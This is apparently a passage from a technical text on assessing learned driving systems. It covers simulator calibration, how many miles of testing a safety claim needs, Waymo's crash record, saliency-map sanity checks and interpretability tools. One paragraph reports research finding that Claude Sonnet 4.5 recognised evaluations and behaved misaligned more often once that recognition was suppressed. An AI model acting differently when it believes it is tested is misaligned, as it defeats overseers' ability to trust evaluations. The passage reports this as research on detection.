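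The behaviour of other road users is the hardest part to simulate. In a replay of recorded traffic, cars follow their original paths, so one will drive straight through a simulated shuttle that stops in its way. Programmed drivers respond, but only in the ways their programmers expected. If they always give way, a policy trained by trial and error in the simulator may learn to pull out in front of them. Measuring friction more accurately won't correct this. People may also treat a driverless shuttle differently from the human-driven vehicles in the recordings.

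### Randomising and calibrating the simulator

Developers can deal with uncertainty about real-world physics by training a policy in randomised simulation, where each run draws quantities such as friction, vehicle weight, brake delay and lighting from a range of values. The policy has to work throughout the range, and developers hope that the real values lie inside it. An assessor can use the same technique in testing to find out which values make the system fail.

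OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) tested randomised training on a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or succeeded 50 times in a row. With randomisation, the median was 50 successes in simulation but 13 in ten trials on the physical hand. Without it, the physical median was 0. The policy therefore needed randomisation to work on the physical hand, but its simulated median was still almost four times its physical median.

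Randomisation can't help with an effect that the simulator doesn't represent. If the simulator has no model of water building up under a tyre, no range of friction values will reproduce a skid that begins suddenly at a certain speed. Very wide ranges may also make a policy too cautious to be useful, because it must cope with implausible conditions.

Calibration uses real measurements to narrow the ranges. The shuttle's engineers might make 40 emergency stops on a track, adjust the simulator's friction and brake delay to match 20 of them, and use it to predict the other 20. If the real shuttle stops 0.3 metres later than predicted on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the engineers can require a gap of 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 metres before they count a simulated stop as safe. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 2% of real stops will overrun the prediction by more than 1.3 metres.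 The margin applies only to surfaces and speeds like those in the track tests.

A simulator can agree with the track in most cases and still be poor at finding failures. Imagine that engineers run the same 100 scenarios in both:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 3 | 2 |

The simulator and the track agree in 92 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulator predicted only 2 of the 7 failures on the track. If it had predicted a pass in every scenario, it would have agreed with the track in 93. An assessor should therefore ask what share of real failures the simulator predicted, and the comparison has to include enough difficult scenarios to produce failures.

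### Assessing the simulator's credibility

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, amended in March 2026, sets out how a manufacturer must justify its simulator. The manufacturer must describe what the simulator is for and what it leaves out, check the code for errors, and vary the inputs to find which ones affect the results most. It must also compare simulated results with real ones and estimate how much uncertainty the inputs, parameters and modelling assumptions introduce into the output. If the output is too uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin, like the 1.3 metres for the shuttle. It records all of this in a "simulation handbook", and the approval authority may run its own physical tests.

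The manufacturer also chooses, and must justify, the measure of agreement and the threshold for passing. The rules set no figure that would prevent it from choosing the 92% above. The regulation also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios. This relies on the same inference from a sample to new situations that makes the learned system hard to certify. The inference is often reasonable for the laws of motion, because a well-tested braking formula applies at speeds between those measured, but it is much weaker for rendered images and human behaviour.

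The UN rules likewise require credible test environments, and the international specification ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, offers a common way to assess them (ISO, 2026). According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers how well the simulation environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Use matters because a simulator that is accurate on dry roads is misleading when used to approve driving on ice. Manufacturers can include the results in their evidence for Regulation 185, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

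The specification covers both open-loop and closed-loop testing. It covers neither the performance of the driving system nor the validation of individual models, such as a simulated camera or set of tyres. A shuttle could therefore fail its tests in a qualified simulator, and an assessor would still need separate evidence that the simulated camera was accurate. Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the specification, said it hoped to see it extended to the latest simulation methods.

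Some details of the UN approach are also unsettled. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that the forum may adopt official guidance on the driving rules in March 2027. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) summarises a UN workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations, which listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters still to be agreed.

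### Scenarios that nobody listed

Crash records are an obvious source of test scenarios, but they mostly show how human drivers fail, often because they are tired or drunk. The records probably include no one who braked hard for a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus, a mistake that a learned system may make. A suite built only from past incidents would test the shuttle on problems it is unlikely to have, such as fatigue, and miss some of the likely ones.

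According to Foretellix, Regulation 185 calls for scenarios from data, expert knowledge and random generation. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and treat close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. An assessor can also use the overlap between teams to make a rough estimate of the total number of hazards, with a method that biologists use to count fish. If one team lists 80 hazards, another lists 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The teams have found 92 different hazards, so about 8 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

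### Tuning to a published test

A manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can adjust its system until it passes them. The European Commission's regulation lists many track tests, some with exact values, such as a dummy pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h or a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. 51WORLD sells a simulator with 890 ready-made scenarios based on China's planned standard for automated driving. Such lists let everyone check systems against the same minimum, and practising on them can improve a system. But repeatedly tuning a system to the same tests, like reusing a test set, makes the pass rate overstate how well the system will perform outside them.

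The UN rules reduce this problem by relying less on fixed tests. They put more weight on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report accompanying UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The drawback is that the result depends more on the assessor's judgment, and two authorities may judge the same evidence differently.

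An assessor can check for tuning by keeping some tests secret. For the shuttle, the assessor could choose the pedestrian dummy's speed at random between 3 and 12 km/h, change its clothes and starting point, and reveal these details only on the day of the test. If the shuttle passes all 50 published tests but only 41 of 50 secret variations of similar difficulty, the published result overstates its performance. Once the manufacturer has seen and corrected the nine failures, the assessor needs new secret variations to find out whether the shuttle has improved in general or only on those nine cases.

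## Calculating how much testing a safety claim needs

The shuttle's right turn may fail at most 1.4 times per million encounters with a cyclist. A short calculation gives the number of successful turns needed to demonstrate that.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a failure in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). For 95% confidence, the assessor finds the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

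e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The shuttle would need to make about 2.1 million right turns past a cyclist (3 / 0.0000014) without a failure. At 7,000 a year, that would take about 300 years.

The rule works equally well for miles or hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied it to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

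The US rate was 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). It was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. At 1.02, the requirement is 294 million miles, and it grows as human driving gets safer.

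Even a car with half the human death rate would often fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles and have only a 22% chance of finishing without any. A test that allows one death needs 465 million miles, and one that allows two needs 617 million. The assessor has to choose how many deaths to allow before the test starts. If the assessor instead started with the shorter test and extended it to 465 million miles after one death, a car no safer than human drivers would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

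### Showing that a car is safer than human drivers

Demonstrating an improvement takes far more driving, because the assessor has to tell two similar death rates apart. Kalra and Paddock use this formula, in which each r is a number of deaths per mile:

n = r_car × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r_human − r_car))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate of 1.09, n is 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. At the latest US rate, n is 12.1 billion miles.

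The number is so large because chance alone can produce a difference as big as the one being tested. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the safer car 43, a difference of 11. A count that averages 43 typically varies by about √43, or 6.6. To pass, the car's count must be below the human average by 1.645 times that, which is also 11, so the car would pass only about half the time. For a 5% improvement, the requirement is 215 billion miles.

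*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for basing such estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20% improvement, where the counts reach dozens of deaths, but it matters for a large one. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 190 million miles at the latest US rate, which is too few because even a record with no deaths needs 294 million. The exact probability that such a car would pass the test allowing two deaths in 617 million miles is 87%.

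Regulators could also require only that the car be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, a test Kalra and Paddock mention. If the permitted margin were 20% and the car were actually 20% better than human drivers, about 3 billion miles would be enough.

### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock.

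The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time, about a thirtieth of the hours the test requires.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible ways to reduce the testing needed, for NASA. One is to extrapolate from how much each bug fix lowers the chance of failure. In a program they analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight.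 Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In a command-and-control system they describe, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

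Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of the software. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with failures of the other, both will fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment can establish independence at this level. There is even less reason to assume independence for neural networks trained on the same data, because they may learn the same shortcut.

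Both papers are about hand-written software, but their calculations treat the program as a black box, so they apply equally to learned models. Testing can still support modest claims. For example, 30,000 failure-free hours are enough to show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, nearly all the confidence must come from something other than testing.

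### What the count takes for granted

The rule of three applies to one version of the software. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, judging by its June total and the March total in Quartz (2026). If a company with a fleet of that size released new software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. If a version had no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 17 times the US average.

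Counting earlier versions' miles toward a new version is safe only if the update made nothing worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update introduces a fault that makes deaths 100 times as frequent. The expected death rate is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. Retraining a neural network changes many parameters at once, so it is hard to argue that a fix affects only the fault it was meant to remove.

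The mix of driving conditions also has to stay the same. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, 1% of them in snow, the upper limit on its death rate is 1 per 100 million miles overall. For snow alone, the limit is 100 per 100 million miles, because the fleet has driven only 3 million miles in snow. In a new city where 20% of driving is in snow, snow could therefore account for up to 20 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

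Finally, the exposures must be independent, but a single event can affect every car in a fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. But some stopped and blocked traffic because the cars were requesting confirmation from remote staff faster than the staff could respond. These crossings are closer to one test of how the fleet copes with a power cut than to 7,000. Even after 30 power cuts without a serious failure, the upper limit on the probability of a serious failure would still be about 10% per power cut.

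### Reducing the number of miles

An assessor usually has some evidence before testing begins, since design reviews, simulation and the record of earlier versions may suggest that a system is safe. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test record. The assessor states a limited prior belief, for example 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. It assigns 90% probability to a rate of exactly a tenth of the human rate and the remaining 10% to a rate just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.

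Let p be the human death rate and ε a tenth of it. After n miles without a death,

confidence = 0.9·e^(−εn) / (0.9·e^(−εn) + 0.1·e^(−pn))

The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A clean record over n miles multiplies these odds by e^((p − ε)n), so (p − ε)n must equal ln(19/9), or about 0.75. At the latest US rate, this takes 81 million miles instead of 294 million.

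The saving depends almost entirely on the prior belief. With a prior confidence of 50%, the requirement is 321 million miles, more than without the method, and with 95% it is zero. An assessor should therefore examine the reasons for the 90% at least as carefully as the mileage. The assessor also needs to state a lowest plausible death rate beforehand, in case anyone dies. Without one, the most pessimistic reading of "at most a tenth" is that a good car never kills anyone, so a single death would reduce the confidence to zero.

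After an update, an assessor can use the method to count the old version's miles as evidence, provided they can justify a belief that the new version is no worse. For aircraft the method doesn't help enough, because the same 90% belief only reduces the required testing from 3 billion hours to about 830 million. This is in line with Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion that combining evidence raises the level one can demonstrate but does not solve the problem.

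Counting more frequent events also shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing that a driverless car matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing that it matches the rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a reply to their report, argues that crashes might be the better measure, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from becoming fatal.

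That argument assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, there is one death for every 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars crashed half as often but had one death for every 50 crashes, they would kill 74% more people per mile. Near misses, such as emergency braking, are even more frequent than crashes, but using them to judge safety also requires assuming that fewer near misses mean fewer crashes. A cautious car might avoid collisions by braking hard more often.

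Simulation can make rare events more frequent. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles in real traffic, and engineers make this happen every 10 miles in a simulator. In 10,000 simulated miles, the system faces 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and crashes in 5 of them. Importance weighting corrects for the higher frequency by counting each crash as 1/1,000 of a crash. The estimated rate is therefore 5 × 0.001 / 10,000, or one crash in 2 million real miles.

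Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to matter. They also drove a real car on test tracks among such virtual vehicles. They reported that this method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. It assumes that the simulator is credible and that the engineers know how often each dangerous event occurs in real traffic. If cut-ins are twice as common as the engineers assume, the true rate of crashes caused by cut-ins is twice the estimate. The estimate also omits crashes whose causes are missing from the simulator.

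Butler and Finelli had considered a simpler kind of acceleration, feeding a system inputs faster than they arrive in real life. They found that it helps with systems that receive an input once a day, but not with flight controllers, which receive ten or more a second. Feng and colleagues' approach avoids this limit by leaving out most of the uneventful driving.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of field evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes the human figures from police records and official mileage, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

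The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

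Waymo raised the human figure for all injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The company made no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse there. A more common mistake in such comparisons is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. The US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles.

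The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Those reductions are now 93% and 86%, so the benefit has not shrunk as the service has grown.

Waymo pools crash data from all its software releases, which can hide changes in safety. After 71.1 million miles, it had counted 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. The next 200 million miles added about 46, or 0.23 per million. Better software or a different mix of cities may explain the drop. If a recent release had made the cars more dangerous, the pooled rate would have understated the increase because it includes years of safer driving. Waymo judges new releases by a separate internal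 process and uses the crash record as a later check.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. The cars' crash rate was 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%).

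This supports Waymo's main result with a different method, although the researchers still relied on the company's mileage figures and on their own reading of often vague reports. They also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, which explains part of the reduction in injuries because nobody was inside those cars to be hurt. It can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

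The human crash rate depends heavily on the comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Most of the rest is probably due to location, because Waymo's figure is weighted towards the busy districts its cars serve, while Teoh and colleagues' covers the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the company's comparison and 76% fewer in Teoh and colleagues'.

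A lower crash rate than the human average doesn't make a car safe in every respect. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A fleet can also have specific faults that barely affect its crash rate, and Waymo has recalled its software to correct several of them.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. At the latest US rate, human drivers would have caused 2.8 deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 294 million miles required. The requirement depends on what the assessor counts. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the assessor counts these involvements instead of deaths, 136 million miles without one would be enough. The researchers found that Waymo's cars were involved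 in no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 involvements over that distance.

The record also provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, and critics cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places Waymo enters later.

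When a fleet starts driving in a new city, evidence about common crashes builds up faster than evidence about rare ones. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have had a 15% chance of having none. The evidence on all injury crashes is much stronger, because Waymo's cars had about 7 and human drivers would have had 56.

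Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that demanding near-perfection from driverless cars leads to more deaths by delaying a safer technology, since about 115 Americans die on the roads on an average day. This is a good argument against requiring 294 million miles before a company may enter a new city, but it depends on the cars being safer there too. A small fleet can begin to test that within a few million miles by counting injury crashes. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot programmes, with rules designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

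## Looking inside the model and judging its explanations

Testing can supply only a small part of the confidence an assessor needs when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Looking inside the model could supply more. It could reveal the reason for a particular output, such as braking on an empty road, and give grounds to expect the same behaviour on untested inputs. If an assessor knew that a braking system responded only to the distance and speed of objects ahead, they could expect it to brake for a new type of scooter without testing that scooter.

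### Why outsiders can't follow a model

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three kinds of opacity. The first comes from secrecy, when a company or government withholds the details of its algorithm. The second comes from a lack of skill, since most people can't read code. The third comes from the scale of machine learning, since even an expert with full access can't follow how so many parameters combine to produce an output.

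An assessor can deal with secrecy by demanding access under a confidentiality agreement, and with a lack of skill by hiring engineers. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is mainly a case of secrecy. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner doesn't publish the formula. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that COMPAS's documentation suggests people could follow the formula if they saw it. But access doesn't solve the problem of scale. Reading a detector's 50 million parameters at one per second would take about 19 months and still wouldn't explain why the detector missed a cyclist.

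### How attribution divides the credit

Most attempts to deal with scale produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has given its output. The most common kind is attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, these numbers form a heat map called a saliency map.

One way to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's output is to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. For a model that computes 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is 3 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, whatever their values. But gradients can mislead when a model's confidence is already at its maximum. Suppose a detector's confidence is 2c, where c is the pedestrian's contrast with the background, up to a maximum of 1 at c = 0.5. At c = 0.8, a small change in contrast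 has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the confidence would be zero if there were no contrast.

A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem. It moves gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the input. Between c = 0 and c = 0.8, the gradient is 2 for the first five eighths of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, which is the whole rise in confidence.

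Other methods remove features and record how the output changes. The best known, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a pedestrian detector's confidence is 5% for an image with neither a human shape nor a zebra crossing, 65% with only the shape, 25% with only the crossing and 95% with both. If the shape is added first, it raises confidence by 60 points and the crossing raises it by another 30. If the crossing is added first, it contributes 20 points and the shape 70. Averaging over both orders gives 65 points for the shape and 25 for the crossing, which add up to the 90-point rise. The crossing's 25 points suggest that the detector uses the crossing as a shortcut and might miss people who cross elsewhere.

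These numbers depend on what replaces a missing feature. Software that covers a pedestrian with a grey rectangle creates an image unlike any in the training data, and the detector's response may be caused more by the rectangle than by the pedestrian's absence. Filling the gap with pieces of other images can produce combinations that never occur on a road. The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have about 3.6 million orders, so the software tries only a sample.

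### Checking that a saliency map depends on the model

A saliency map may look the same whatever the model has learned, even when it convincingly highlights a tumour or a pedestrian. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem.

The first test replaces the trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. In the team's experiments, these networks memorised the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. If their maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to those labels.

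The team compared maps partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | What it computes | After randomising the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Effect of changes in the last image-processing layer | The map changes |
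| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a baseline and the image, times the change | The signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values removed at each step | The map barely changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation | The map barely changes |

The maps from guided backpropagation resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with positive and negative signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but people could still make out a bird in the map after several more layers were randomised. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the bird's outline comes partly from the photograph. A reviewer who judged these maps by eye might accept one from a network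 that had learned nothing.

An assessor can ask a manufacturer to run the same two tests on its own system. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both to detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that a method that fails these tests is useless for finding faults, because its maps would look the same whether or not the model had a fault.

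Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. It suggests that random parameters may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map may change partly because of noise, and the change doesn't show the original map was right.

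Even an accurate map only shows where the important pixels are. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the first map would think the network had recognised the dog's face.

### A limit on what attributions can prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the most popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some questions an assessor would ask. The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline, as the 65 and 25 points for the shape and the crossing do. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate term for each feature,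 each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Two pedestrian detectors show how this can mislead a user. Each adds up separate terms for contrast, height and other features. For an image with 50% contrast, the contrast term is 0.4 in both detectors, and its average over the baseline images is 0.1 in both. The two properties therefore force the same contrast attribution, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, for both detectors. But at 55% contrast, the term may rise to 0.45 in the first detector and fall to 0.35 in the second. A user who took the positive attribution to mean that more contrast raises the detector's output would be wrong about the second detector.

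The theorem makes two assumptions. The features must vary continuously, with some baseline examples outside the narrow range of values that interests the user. The family of models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks are. Then, for any rule that turns attributions into a verdict about the model,

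specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst cases over the models in question. Suppose an assessor's rule flags every detector that relies on a watermark with a probability of at least 80%. Then there is some detector that ignores the watermark, yet the rule flags it with a probability of at least 80% too. An assessor who flagged 80% of detectors at random would do just as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on ordinary networks, because a worst case doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. They used five tabular data sets, such as credit applications, and three image data sets. For each one, they trained ten networks and explained 20 examples, then found the true answers by changing features directly and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better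 on some of the tables, but all the methods were comparable to guessing on images. The image test was harder than an assessor's usual task because it treated single pixels as features, whereas a watermark or a zebra crossing covers thousands.

The paper's own remedy is a form of contrastive test, in which the assessor changes a watermark on an X-ray many times and records the model's outputs. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature, n random trials will detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with probability

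1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a range of 5%, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five trials give a 92% chance. For ten features that may interact, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 trials are needed, which would take just over half an hour at ten images a second. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so the assessor needs to suspect a specific feature, such as a watermark, before starting. The result also applies only to X-rays similar to the one the assessor varied.

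### Reading the network's internal activity

Attribution relates a model's inputs to its outputs, while mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation in between. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. Researchers try to identify what those numbers represent and how they lead to the output.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. An assessor worried that a car can't tell electric scooters from bicycles could collect pictures of both, run them through the car's network and train a probe on the activations from one layer. If the probe does no better than guessing, the network may have lost the difference by that layer, although a simple probe can miss information encoded in a complicated way. If the probe is right 97% of the time, the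 information is there, but later layers may not use it.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Anthropic did this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, subtracted it and ran the tests again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This is only a rough estimate of behaviour in real use, because the subtraction reduced the model's recognition of tests without eliminating it, and changing activations can also disturb unrelated behaviour. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random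 directions of the same size.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts in a network without researchers having to choose them in advance, as they must with probes. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so examining units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites, say, 4,000 activations as 100,000 features, of which only a few dozen are active at a time. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original activations and the number or strength of active features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and give it a label, such as "wet road".

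The rebuilt activations leave a lot out. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated the loss by replacing a language model's original activations with an autoencoder's output. The model then usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that such conversions to computing power are hard to make accurately and that autoencoders might still be useful.

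DeepMind's team tested the usefulness of sparse autoencoders and published disappointing results in March 2025. It trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot. Ordinary probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the ones that matter for distribution shift. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to the title of its write-up listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

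Circuit tracing maps how features affect one another. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a small Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that the intermediate step mattered. But they said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. An assessor can't assume that the model processes the other three quarters in a similar way, since the method probably succeeds more often on simpler computations.

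Newer tools improve such readings, but the readings are still incomplete. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect what the model does later, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the average to translate activations into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

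Two leading interpretability teams are no longer mainly trying to understand networks completely. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change to the growing needs of current safety work and doesn't call full understanding impossible, but a manufacturer seeking approval in the next few years can't count on having it.

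### Whether the reasons a model writes are the real ones

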